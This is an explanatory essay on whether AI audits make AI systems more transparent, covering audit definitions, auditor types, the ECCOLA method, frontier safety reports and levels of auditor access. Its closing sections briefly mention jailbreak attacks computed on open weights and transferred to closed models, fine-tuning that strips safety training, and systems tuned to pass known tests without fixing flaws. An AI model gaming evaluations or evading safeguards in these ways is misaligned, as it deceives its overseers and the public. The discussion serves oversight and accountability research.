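# Audits as a means of making AI systems more transparent

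## What counts as an audit and what counts as transparency

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it (the auditee), that applies stated criteria and reports a finding. Technology companies audit their own products and pay consultancies to do so. Regulators, academics and journalists examine the same products from outside, and many of them call that auditing too. Transparency means that a named recipient can get true and usable information about an AI system or about how its developer made it. Policy discussions tend to mention audits and transparency together because an audit generates information that outsiders would otherwise lack. But an audit may leave nobody outside the company better informed, and a company may publish a good deal about a system that no one has audited.

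AI auditing borrows from two traditions, which partly explains why its practitioners disagree about what counts as an audit. The first is financial auditing, in which a professional checks an organisation's records, usually with its cooperation, so that people with a stake in it can rely on them. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, traces the word "audit" to the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and dates modern financial auditing from 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to issue audited accounts to investors. The second tradition is the "audit study" in social science, a field experiment that often looks for discrimination. In one example from the review, researchers answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés under different names, and the résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to draw a callback than those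 with black-sounding names.

### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary standards for industry, gives a general definition of an audit in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets a set of criteria. A new edition replaced this one in 2026 in response to the spread of remote and hybrid audits, according to BSI's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). The terms in the 2018 definition are still convenient for describing the parts of an audit.

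*AI auditing* (2024), a paper on audits as a route to accountability, requires an audit to have a specific and concrete object. A test of one vendor's face recognition product has one, while an essay on the dangers of face recognition in general does not. An audit also needs criteria, which according to ISO may be laws, contracts, or the organisation's own policies and procedures. For example, "The tool scores women's applications four points lower on average" is a measurement, and it becomes an audit finding when someone compares it with a rule about how large the gap may be.

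Evidence, for ISO, consists of records, statements of fact or other information that bears on the criteria and that someone can verify. Auditors mostly work from samples, because they have limited time and money, so even a careful audit supports its conclusion only up to a point. The usual name for that degree of justified confidence is assurance. As for the auditor, *AI auditing* asks for separation from the team that engineered the system, and lets a company's own employees qualify if they are separate enough. (Whether such an auditor deserves belief is a further question.)

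Auditors reach a finding by comparing evidence with criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) recommends that external audits reach a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that people who rely on the audits can act.

The definitions differ on the last part, the recipient. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who work on AI audits, includes in its definition that the auditor gives findings and recommendations to the auditee, the public, or another party such as a regulator or a court. ISO's definition does not mention publication, and its guidelines list confidentiality among the seven principles of auditing. A confidential report to the auditee's managers is therefore enough to complete an audit under either definition. The findings become public only if someone chooses to publish them or a law requires it.

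### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

Several related activities are often mistaken for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most recent attempt to distinguish them, defines an "assessment" as any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer. It uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing those properties, and "verification" for confirming whether a particular claim is true. An audit may include both, but it is systematic, based on evidence, and intended to assure somebody that a claim holds or that a standard has been met.

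*Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report audits, describes an evaluation as the test that the auditor runs on the model during the audit. The evaluation may be a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), a study of how much a system helps people with some piece of work, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. A red team that gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions has shown that the chatbot can produce them. An auditor would then check whether this breaches the developer's stated policy or some outside standard, and report the answer.

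*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes impact assessments as less strictly defined than audits and broader in scope, with room for reflection on trade-offs and on consequences beyond the product itself. Organisations usually conduct their own. Whether the examiners compare the system with expectations fixed beforehand, as in an audit, is a better test of the difference than timing. *Making Audits Meaningful*, a policy brief on content moderation by Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar, says that impact assessments usually come before an organisation adopts a technology, whereas audits can happen at any time and repeatedly. But *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) lists one kind of impact assessment for before launch and another for after it.

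Certification is one use of audits. A certifying body relies on an audit to declare that a product or management system meets a standard. Buyers who see the certificate learn that the auditor was satisfied, but often learn little about the evidence.

### Who audits, and what they examine

Auditors sort audits into first-, second- and third-party, and unfortunately they do not agree on how. The table sets three schemes side by side.

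| Who examines the system | ISO | Raji and colleagues | *Who Audits the Auditors?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate team inside the company | First party | First party | First party |
| A consultancy that the company pays | First party, unless it is a certification body | Third party, if engaged as an independent auditor | Second party |
| A customer of the company | Second party | Second party | No category |
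| A regulator | Third party | Third party | Third party |
| A journalist with no tie to the company | No category | By convention, not an audit | Third party |

Other schemes classify auditors differently. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), for instance, limits first-party audits to the developing team and counts a different team in the same organisation as a second party. A consultancy doing the same paid work can therefore be a first, second or third party, depending on the scheme.

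For questions of transparency the most useful scheme goes by the auditor's tie to the auditee, since a contract often settles who controls the report. On that basis the auditee itself performs a first-party audit, a contractor or customer of the auditee performs a second-party audit, and an outsider with no such tie performs a third-party audit. A firm that a developer pays is a second party, even where brochures or statutes call it independent. The label has caused real quarrels. Two academics, Wilson and Mislove, examined the candidate-screening company pymetrics as its contractors and published the results at a research conference. Members of that research community then objected in an open letter, as *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts, because pymetrics was marketing as a "third-party audit" a study that it had funded and that several of its employees had co-written. (When Brundage and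 colleagues call for third-party audits, they too include firms that the auditee pays, though they want alternatives to that arrangement.)

AI audits also differ in what the auditor examines. Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which focus on the system's properties and capabilities, from process-oriented ones, which focus on the company's governance structures and quality management. Wilson and Mislove's audit of the screening company pymetrics was technology-oriented, since they read its code and tested its performance on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA, hired by the rival firm HireVue, leaned towards the process side by reviewing documentation and interviewing people inside and outside the company.

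Testing a system can show that it treats two groups differently without revealing whether the cause is the training data, a design decision or a skipped check. A review of procedures can confirm that the company holds the right meetings and keeps the right files even when its product doesn't work as it should. Mökander wants auditors to combine the two methods, and Brundage and colleagues add a further reason to do so when they warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges the whole organisation's risk from one component. For example, a model that a company uses only internally can do harm that no test of its public products would detect.

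The terminology is also unsettled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for technology-oriented work and calls the combination "assurance", partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact. Most of the literature uses "audit" for both, and using "assurance" only for the degree of confidence avoids giving the word two meanings.

Either kind of audit needs something to examine. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability as the features of a system, and of the processes around it, that make an audit possible. These include documentation, logs, and data that an examiner can trace to its source. If a developer never recorded which data went into a model, even an auditor with full access will not find out.

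### Transparency of what, to whom, for what use

A claim that a system is transparent needs to specify what information is available, to whom, and for what use. A table of error rates by ethnic group may give a regulator what it needs for a discrimination inquiry but be of little help to a rejected applicant who wants to know which answer on the form led to the rejection. A million lines of source code on a public website are informative only to a few specialists. The information also has to be accurate, because false information doesn't inform anyone, however widely it circulates.

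The transparency measures that Bloch-Wehba and colleagues compare for online platforms give different information to different recipients. A notice gives one user the reason a post disappeared. A transparency report gives regulators and the public aggregate figures, but these are hard to compare because each platform picks its own metrics. A data access scheme serves researchers. A register, like those tried in Amsterdam and Helsinki, lists for residents the automated systems the city uses. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues also include audits, which differ in that they can give a regulator direct access to material inside the firm.

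Information about the system also differs from information about its development. The first includes the system's outputs, its accuracy, its known failures and the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. The second includes the training data, the tests the developer ran, the results it set aside, and the decisions managers made based on them. Someone can have one kind of information without the other. A researcher who downloads a model's weights can run any experiment on the model, but will not learn from those experiments whether the company's safety staff advised against release.

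Transparency is different from both explainability and auditability. Verma and colleagues use "explainability" to mean making a system's technical and decision-making processes understandable to people. A bank can clearly explain a refusal to a customer while keeping its model secret. Some explanation techniques also fit a second, simpler model to imitate the first, so the explanation may be easy to follow but wrong. Transparency would give somebody the means to check it. Auditability differs from transparency because a system can be open to a thorough audit by one authorised examiner while remaining closed to everyone else.

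Accountability requires more than information. Someone must be entitled to question the company, the company must have to answer, and a bad answer must have consequences. *AI auditing* counts an examination as an audit only if accountability is among its aims. This condition has a clear appeal, but it would exclude an examination that a company commissions purely for reassurance or publicity. Such an examination could then not be criticized as audit-washing, which is the use of a weak or narrow audit to give a false impression of scrutiny. It seems better to count it as an audit and judge it a poor one.

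The main recipients of an audit's findings are the auditee's managers, regulators and the public. Disclosure, strictly speaking, means passing findings or evidence to someone other than the auditor and the auditee, so a report that goes only to the managers does not count, though it can still lead to changes. Amazon dropped a prospective hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The case is known only because the press reported it in 2018, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* treats it as an exception, since first-party audits usually stay out of public view. Disclosure to a regulator gives the findings to people who may have legal powers to demand more. Disclosure to the public reaches users, researchers and journalists, but also competitors and anyone who hopes to break the system's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose full reports for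 boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for outsiders, so that a single audit would make a company more transparent to some people than to others.

### Three constructed cases

Suppose a journalist submits two thousand pairs of applications, differing only in the applicant's name, to a résumé-ranking product that anyone can use online. The journalist publishes the method and the scores, and states the criterion that equal applications should receive equal scores. Sources differ on whether this kind of work counts as an audit. Raji and colleagues note that oversight by journalists and academics, though important, does not conventionally count as one, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* follows them and requires formal access to the system. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, however, cites as a third-party audit an analysis by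 the news organisation ProPublica of a reoffending-prediction score that wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than it did white defendants.

The restrictive view is right that an outsider who sees only outputs can support only modest conclusions. That is a reason to attach less assurance to the finding, but hardly a reason to deny that there is one. The journalist has an object, a criterion, evidence, a finding and a readership, and so has carried out a third-party, technology-oriented audit. A reporter who only collected the product's funniest mistakes would not have done so. Managers, regulators and the public can all learn from the article how the product scored those applications at that time, but not why it scored them that way.

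Suppose a regulator's inspectors use statutory powers to examine the same company. They read the training records, interview engineers, run their own tests, and tell the company in a confidential letter that it has broken two legal duties. Few people would dispute that this is an audit. ISO lists government agencies among third-party auditors, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* treats regulatory inspection as one of two basic kinds of algorithmic audit. The inspection covers both technology and process. The regulator learns a great deal about the system and its development, and the managers learn where they fall short. The public learns nothing, perhaps not even that the inspection took place, unless the regulator later brings a case or publishes a summary.

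The company's own published safety report is the hardest of the three to classify. AI developers commonly release a "system card" with a new model, describing its properties and risks. If the card only lists test scores, it reports an evaluation. If a team separate from the builders has checked the model against limits in the company's written safety policy, and the card gives the verdict, it reports a first-party audit. Results from outside testers, which system cards often quote, may come from second- or third-party work, but the rest of the card is still the company's own account. The public may get more detail about training and testing from such a card than from the journalist's article, and certainly more than from the regulator's letter. But the company chooses what to include. Its managers can know what it left out, while a regulator who relies on the published card sees only what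 the public sees.

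## The argument that audits make AI systems more transparent

Some software developers already treat audits as a way to make their projects transparent, according to a small study from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. The companies ranged from a healthcare software firm with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. Vakkuri and colleagues published the study in a business ethics journal in 2022.

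The researchers asked practical questions, such as whether the company could trace a decision during development back to the person who made it. They avoided asking about ethics directly because people understand the word in different ways. They also treated transparency of systems separately from transparency of systems development. They counted a company as committed to either kind only if its staff reported both concern about it and action on it.

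Interviewees at four of the five companies said they were concerned about transparency of development and had acted on it. They relied mainly on documentation, chiefly of code, which shows who made each change and when. The researchers concluded that documentation and audits are established practices in software engineering that "form the basis in producing transparency" in AI projects.

The interviews support that conclusion only weakly for audits. Four of the six interviewees named documentation, but only two, a senior data scientist at a large software company and the development lead at the healthcare firm, named audits. The paper does not describe what the auditors examined or who read their results, and Vakkuri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the companies' documentation was sufficient. The interviewees wanted to keep track of work inside a project, often because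 a customer expected it, and they saw little reason for users to look inside the system. All five companies were Finnish or took part through a Finnish branch. The study is decent evidence that some developers use audits to inform themselves and perhaps their customers, but it provides no evidence about whether audits inform regulators or the public.

A second paper from 2022 covers more companies. *How Do Software Companies Deal with Artificial Intelligence Ethics?* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2022) compared the practices of 39 companies with the seven requirements in the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. According to the abstract, there is a notable gap between guidelines and practice, and companies especially neglected two requirements that are new to software development: societal and environmental well-being, and diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The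 abstract does not mention audits, auditability or transparency, but it supports a general caution that companies do not necessarily do what guidelines recommend, and this applies to auditability too.

### Auditability in the EU guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent group that the European Commission set up, published the guidelines in 2019. In 2020 it published an assessment list that organisations can use to check their own systems. Verma and colleagues trace the EU's regulatory work on auditability to these two documents, which helped lead to the AI Act of 2024.

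Transparency and accountability are separate requirements among the seven. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the assessment list puts auditability under accountability, next to risk management. Auditability therefore depends on whether someone entitled to judge the developer could reconstruct what the developer did, whereas under transparency a developer could improve it by showing more material to more people. The survey accordingly treats it as crucial to check whether the developer has traceability mechanisms that help a third party audit the system. Traceability means that an examiner can follow a decision back through the steps, data and people that produced it.

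*A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) gives a common form of the argument in the literature. If a system is auditable, people can trace and validate its decisions and correct biases, errors or unethical practices, and this transparency builds trust among users. But the paper also notes that auditability may require transparency. *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) similarly holds that transparent development methods make possible the accountability measures that help auditors.

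Audits can both depend on transparency and produce it without circularity, because the transparency is to different people. Good records make development transparent to the company's own staff and to an auditor whom the company lets in. An audit may then make it transparent to people outside, but only if the auditor or the company tells them something. Much of the optimism about audits comes from treating transparency to insiders as if it were transparency to outsiders.

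### How ECCOLA creates records

ECCOLA, a method the Jyväskylä group designed to help developers apply ethical guidelines, shows how a company might create records for an auditor to use. *ECCOLA* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2020) describes a deck of 21 cards under eight themes, including transparency, data, fairness and accountability. Each card explains why an issue matters, suggests questions for the team to consider and gives a practical example. Half of each card is left blank for notes.

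*A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021) describes how a team uses the cards in sprints, the short work cycles into which many software teams divide a project. The team first selects the cards relevant to the coming sprint and writes down its reasons. During the sprint it reviews those cards and notes what it did about each one. At the end it evaluates the planned actions, revises the deck and picks cards for the next sprint.

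According to Vakkuri and colleagues, ECCOLA "produces transparency of systems development", because the team's notes and the requirements it adds to its list of planned work document its ethical decisions. Suppose a team building a recruitment tool notes on a card that it decided against using applicants' postcodes because they correlate with ethnicity. An auditor who reads the card two years later can learn this even if everyone on the team has left. Without the card, the auditor might see that the model does not use postcodes but could not tell whether the team had considered using them.

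Most of the evidence for the method comes from students. On a university course, 27 teams used three successive versions of the cards while working on ideas for autonomous shipping, and the researchers collected the cards and read the notes. They found that the teams had analysed ethical issues and changed their ideas as a result, although the method was cumbersome. Two members of a real blockchain project then used an adapted version, and eight researchers tried a later one in a conference workshop. So the cards left records that someone outside the team could read, but the readers had designed the method and knew what to look for.

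An earlier experiment by the group suggests that such records are fragile. The researchers required five student teams to use RESOLVEDD, a procedure from business ethics for making ethical decisions. The procedure made the development process more transparent, but the teams quickly lost their commitment to it when it was no longer compulsory. A company under deadline pressure seems unlikely to be more diligent than students supervised by their teachers.

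The cards also record only what a team chose to write about its own deliberations, which is no substitute for a log of training runs or an inventory of data sources. *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* examined the deck for three kinds of governance practice and found corporate governance on every card, data governance less often, and information governance least often. Auditors would probably want the reverse order. ECCOLA does not require anyone to publish the notes, and one of the transparency cards leaves the team to decide whether communication with audiences such as the general public is relevant.

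### The theory of ethics-based auditing

ECCOLA provides records but no independent person to examine them. Ethics-based auditing is the best-known theory of how that examination should work. *Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024), a review of the academic literature, contrasts two definitions. In the first, the auditor looks for an algorithm's negative effects on people's rights and interests. In the second, from Mökander and colleagues, the auditor follows a structured process to check whether an organisation's or a system's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The review adopts the second, which is also closer to ordinary auditing because it starts from criteria.

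The case for ethics-based auditing rests on procedural transparency, or openness about the steps by which an organisation designs and deploys a system. Its advocates argue that even if nobody can fully explain how a complex model reached a particular output, people can still find out what purpose the managers set, what data the engineers chose, which tests they ran and who approved the release. If an organisation follows a regular procedure and documents it, an auditor can trace a harmful outcome back through the decisions that led to it and identify who should answer for them. On this view, the auditor's job is to verify the organisation's claims about its systems and processes, and to make sure that enough documentation exists to answer later inquiries from public authorities or from individuals affected by a decision.

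Because the full contents of an audit might expose personal data or trade secrets, advocates would let only authorised auditors see the sensitive parts, while the organisation stays open about its procedure. A bank could, for instance, disclose that an outside auditor tested its lending model for equal error rates between men and women, and how often the auditor repeats the test, without releasing any customer's file. The bank's customers would then know more than before, though they would learn more about the checking than about the model.

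The theory also lets an organisation choose which ethical principles the auditor applies. This is sensible because norms differ between industries and countries, and some definitions of fairness are incompatible. But an organisation that adopts undemanding principles can pass an honest audit. An outsider who hears only that it passed learns very little, so the organisation would have to disclose the principles along with the result.

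The academic literature contains less evidence that audits make AI systems more transparent than its volume would suggest. Laine and colleagues started with 3,331 search results and narrowed them to 343 for full reading. They count regulators and the wider public among the main stakeholders of ethics-based auditing, and they find that the literature offers stakeholders guidance, tools, and awareness and empowerment. Those are contributions of research papers, and a catalogue of proposed methods cannot show whether regulators and the public have learned anything from real audits.

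### The argument in five premises

These sources supply the parts of an argument that they mostly leave implicit. It runs as follows:

1. The developer has records of the system and of how it was made.
2. The auditor can see enough of those records, and of the system itself, to judge it against the criteria.
3. The auditor's findings are sound.
4. The findings reach regulators and the public.
5. Regulators and the public can use what they receive.

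If all five premises hold, an audit makes an AI system more transparent to regulators and the public. If any one of them fails completely for some recipient, the audit does nothing for that recipient, even if the other four hold. An excellent audit that is never released fails on the fourth premise. A published report based on an hour's conversation with the sales department satisfies the fourth premise but fails on the second, and it may well leave its readers worse off.

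The argument depends on all five premises, so a modest weakness in each adds up. If each premise held in four out of five audits, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third of audits (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The numbers are invented, and independence is unrealistic. When a regulator can demand documents and inspect a system, the second premise largely holds, and so does the fourth as far as the regulator is concerned. A company with something to hide may keep poor records, restrict the auditor and suppress the report. Because the premises tend to hold or fail together, audits probably vary more in how much they reveal than the calculation implies.

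The conclusion is also only that audits make AI systems more transparent than they were, so each premise can hold to a degree. If outsiders knew nothing about a system before, an auditor who sees half of the relevant records and publishes a two-page summary has still added to what they know.

### Whether the records exist

The first premise gets the least attention of the five, perhaps because people assume that software companies document their work. For *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020) surveyed 249 people at 211 software companies, 106 of which developed AI. In the survey, 26% reported that documentation was scarce or absent, and another 43% considered it sufficient to document what mandatory regulations required.

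The survey also asked whether the company could trace decisions back to individuals, which is close to what the EU's expert group means by auditability. Respondents at 43% of the companies said it could. The researchers doubted even this figure, because many of the same companies gave written answers that did not fit this claim. Respondents thought mostly about transparency towards the development team and to some extent towards users. Few had considered transparency towards public authorities, and 19% answered "I don't know" when asked about it.

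These figures are from 2020, and most of the companies were Finnish (111) or American (53), so they are weak evidence of how a large AI developer keeps its files in 2026. They come from the companies' own staff, who would presumably tend to overstate their diligence. The answers did not differ notably between companies that developed AI and those that did not, so the gaps in documentation look like an ordinary failing of the software industry rather than one peculiar to machine learning.

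Perhaps the most informative result is that a large group documents only what the law requires. This suggests that for many companies regulation determines how much an auditor will find. The interviews at five companies suggest the same. The developer at the healthcare firm, one of the two interviewees who mentioned audits, said the company took strict regulatory requirements as given, and listed regulation among the reasons for its documentation and audit trail.

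More recent studies cover more companies but mostly look at what companies publish. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) reports that public commitment to AI governance frameworks remains low. Many companies publish an AI strategy, but how they carry it out is less clear, and policies on training data and on user and third-party data are limited. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, which developed the initiative with UNESCO, gathered the data from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, so the sample includes many firms that use AI but do not build it.

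A company that publishes nothing about its training data may still keep a detailed internal inventory of it. The initiative's findings therefore show that outsiders lack information, which is the problem audits are supposed to solve, but not that the records are missing. Conversely, a company may publish a strategy but have nothing else to show an auditor who asks for minutes, test logs and sign-offs.

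Even where developers keep records, those records may not suit an auditor. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes current documentation as fragmented and inconsistent with what industry and regulators require. It lists several things an auditor needs to find: the system's intended use, its parameters, its algorithm and the rationale for it, its measured performance, its limitations and the origin of its data. A company may have all of this information, but scattered across code repositories, chat messages and its engineers' memories.

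Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are in a better position, at least on testing. They publish scores from safety tests, so they must have recorded them. They also keep unpublished material. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compare three developers' safety reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They note that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for when a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability, and they urge the company to share these more publicly.

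The first premise holds well for safety tests at the leading developers and poorly for the reasoning behind design decisions at ordinary software companies. For much in between, such as the reasons for excluding a data source, outsiders have no good evidence either way. Audits can still help where records are missing. Testing the finished system produces evidence that doesn't depend on what the developer wrote down. If a company cannot say who approved a release, that finding is itself worth disclosing. A company that expects an annual audit also has a reason to start keeping records.

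### Could a company simply publish its documents?

A reasonable objection to the argument is that, if the records exist, a company could put them on its website and save the cost of an audit. Regulators and the public would then get the information without an intermediary who might misunderstand or weaken it, and anyone could look for errors. Frontier developers' published safety reports are the closest thing to a trial of this idea, and Reed and colleagues' comparison shows in some detail what they leave out.

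The comparison uses STREAM, a checklist for reporting safety tests that all three researchers had helped write. The current version covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The researchers applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of their time. In most cases, two of the researchers scored each test separately and then settled their differences with the third. They also gave the companies a chance to object before finalising the scores.

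Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the remaining seven, even partly. The reporting on any single test met fewer criteria than these totals, because the companies did well on different ones. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. The equivalent figures were 11 of 23 for the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the Gemini report.

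Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. The Gemini report compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat them on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested that nothing had changed. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single right answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires finding every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

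Neither case looks like concealment. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report had come out. The companies reported true numbers that were hard to interpret, which is probably a more common failing than dishonesty.

Three omissions ran through all the reports. The table gives the explanations that Reed and colleagues consider possible, and their remedies.

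| Missing from all three reports | What a reader cannot judge without it | Possible reason for the omission | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An example question from the test | How hard the test is and how it relates to a real threat | Dangerous content, or fear that future models will train on the question | Publish one example and redact the sensitive parts |
| Full details of how testers prompted and equipped the model | Whether the score is close to the best the model can do | Help to attackers, or commercial value | Give the details to an independent third party, which attests publicly that the testing followed best practice |
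| The results that would have changed the company's conclusion | Whether the conclusion could have come out differently | A preference for weighing the evidence as a whole | Publish an indicative set of such results in advance |

Only one of the three remedies needs an outside examiner. The companies could carry out the other two now, and supply the missing expert scores, by publishing more. STREAM is therefore better evidence for fuller reports than for audits. The comparison is also narrow, covering three reports, one kind of risk and one kind of test. It is becoming dated too, because developers have since replaced the models in those reports, and the researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

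No amount of published detail lets readers verify a company's safety report. They cannot tell whether the company ran a test eleven times and reported the best result, or whether the engineers who ran it objected to the summary. An auditor with access to the logs can find out. The STREAM analysts could identify details missing from a report but could not verify the ones it gave. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", because of how that has gone in other industries.

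Some details also have to stay secret. A full description of how to get a model to perform at its best on a bioweapons test would be useful to people who want to build such weapons, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. They add that many of these details require expert interpretation, so most readers would gain little from the raw material. An auditor can read it on the public's behalf and report a conclusion. STREAM allows for this. If a company withheld a detail as sensitive, the analysts counted it as reported if a third party attested to it.

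Under this arrangement, the public has to trust the auditor. Readers of a company's own report must believe that the company told the truth and left out nothing important, while readers of an auditor's attestation must believe that the auditor was competent, saw the right material and had no reason to be lenient. The attestation is easier to believe only if the auditor's interests differ from the company's, which may not be the case when the auditor depends on the company for its next contract. If the underlying material stays secret, nobody outside can repeat the auditor's work to check it.

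*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, says the missing element is a mechanism for turning a company's governance, measurement and verification into a signal that the market can recognise. It finds no such signal in the principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, or in the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and only a partial one in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. A credible signal would help a hospital choose between two diagnostic products when it cannot examine either. But the hospital would learn little from it, as from any certificate, about how the product works or where it fails.

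Publication and auditing work better together than either does alone. Because OpenAI had published o3's score and the test format, and SecureBio could run the model itself, SecureBio was able to correct the impression that o3 had not improved. A confidential audit of the same test would have left one auditor solely responsible for noticing the error. When a company publishes whatever it safely can, the auditor has the smaller and better-defined job of confirming what was published and vouching for the rest. The public can then check some of the auditor's work against the published part, which gives it some basis for deciding whether to trust the auditor about the rest.

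## How much of an AI system an auditor can see

An auditor can vouch only for what the company lets them examine, and outside examiners of leading AI models often get to examine fairly little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators still receive inconsistent access, limited information that they often cannot verify, and only days to do the work. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor can settle some questions with a few thousand ordinary queries, but others require the company's internal records.

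### What an auditor may examine

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network turns an input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers using fixed values called weights, which the developer sets through training, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer gives scores for the possible answers. The system converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to select an output, such as a word or a decision.

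With black-box access, the auditor submits inputs and sees only the outputs. The auditor can show that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, but cannot show that it never does, because nobody can try every input. Black-box access can also include a version of the model without its usual refusals or safety filters, which helps the auditor separate what the model can do from what its safeguards block.

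Output probabilities show the auditor how close the system came to a different answer. If a lending model rejects one applicant with a probability of 51% and another with 99%, an auditor who sees only the answers sees the same "no" for both. Probabilities also help an auditor search for inputs that make the system fail, because the auditor can see whether each change to an input brings the system closer to failure. Access to some internal information, such as probabilities or activations, is usually called grey-box access.

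Activations help an auditor find out what information the system is using. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can look for pandering in conversations, but finding none is only weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander. If the auditor also has activations, they can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot will not pander in this way.

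White-box access, meaning full access to the weights, lets an auditor investigate what the system could do after someone attacked or modified it. The auditor can calculate which change to an input would shift the output most, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a few new examples) to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training.

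An auditor with access to the training data can investigate where a behaviour came from and whether the developer was entitled to use the material. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. An auditor can also check whether the training data included questions that the developer later used to test the model, which would inflate its scores.

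Internal documents can show how a company behaved, including what it knew before release and whether it followed its own policy. Brundage and colleagues list incident reports, risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. They also list compute accounting, a record of how the company used its computing power, which could reveal a large undisclosed training run.

Staff can explain what the documents leave out and tell the auditor where to look. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), he argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. He is probably exaggerating, since documents written at the time are harder to change than an interviewee's memory. Brundage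 and colleagues treat interviews as a way to verify information and to explore topics that the company documented poorly.

Casper and colleagues call data, documents and similar background "outside-the-box" access, which a company can grant or refuse separately from access to the model.

### The case against black-box audits

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that month that this was insufficient for several reasons. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so they miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They cannot examine the parts of a system separately, and a filter may be hiding what the model behind it would output. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system to pass them without correcting the underlying flaw. Auditors cannot rely on a language model's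 explanations of its decisions either, because the explanations often do not match how it reached them.

Attacks on chatbots support the claim that white-box methods, which rely on access to a model's internals, are powerful. Researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them with the weights of an openly available model and then trying them on the closed ones. This also suggests that an auditor without a model's weights can sometimes apply white-box methods to a similar model and test the results on the one being audited.

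Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. It emphasizes that outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system being audited, that the auditor can choose new inputs, and that the method works whatever the system's design. A minimum may still not be enough, so this is compatible with the view that auditors need more than black-box access. Cen and Alur also say that black-box results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the company gives the auditor the same system that it gives its customers.

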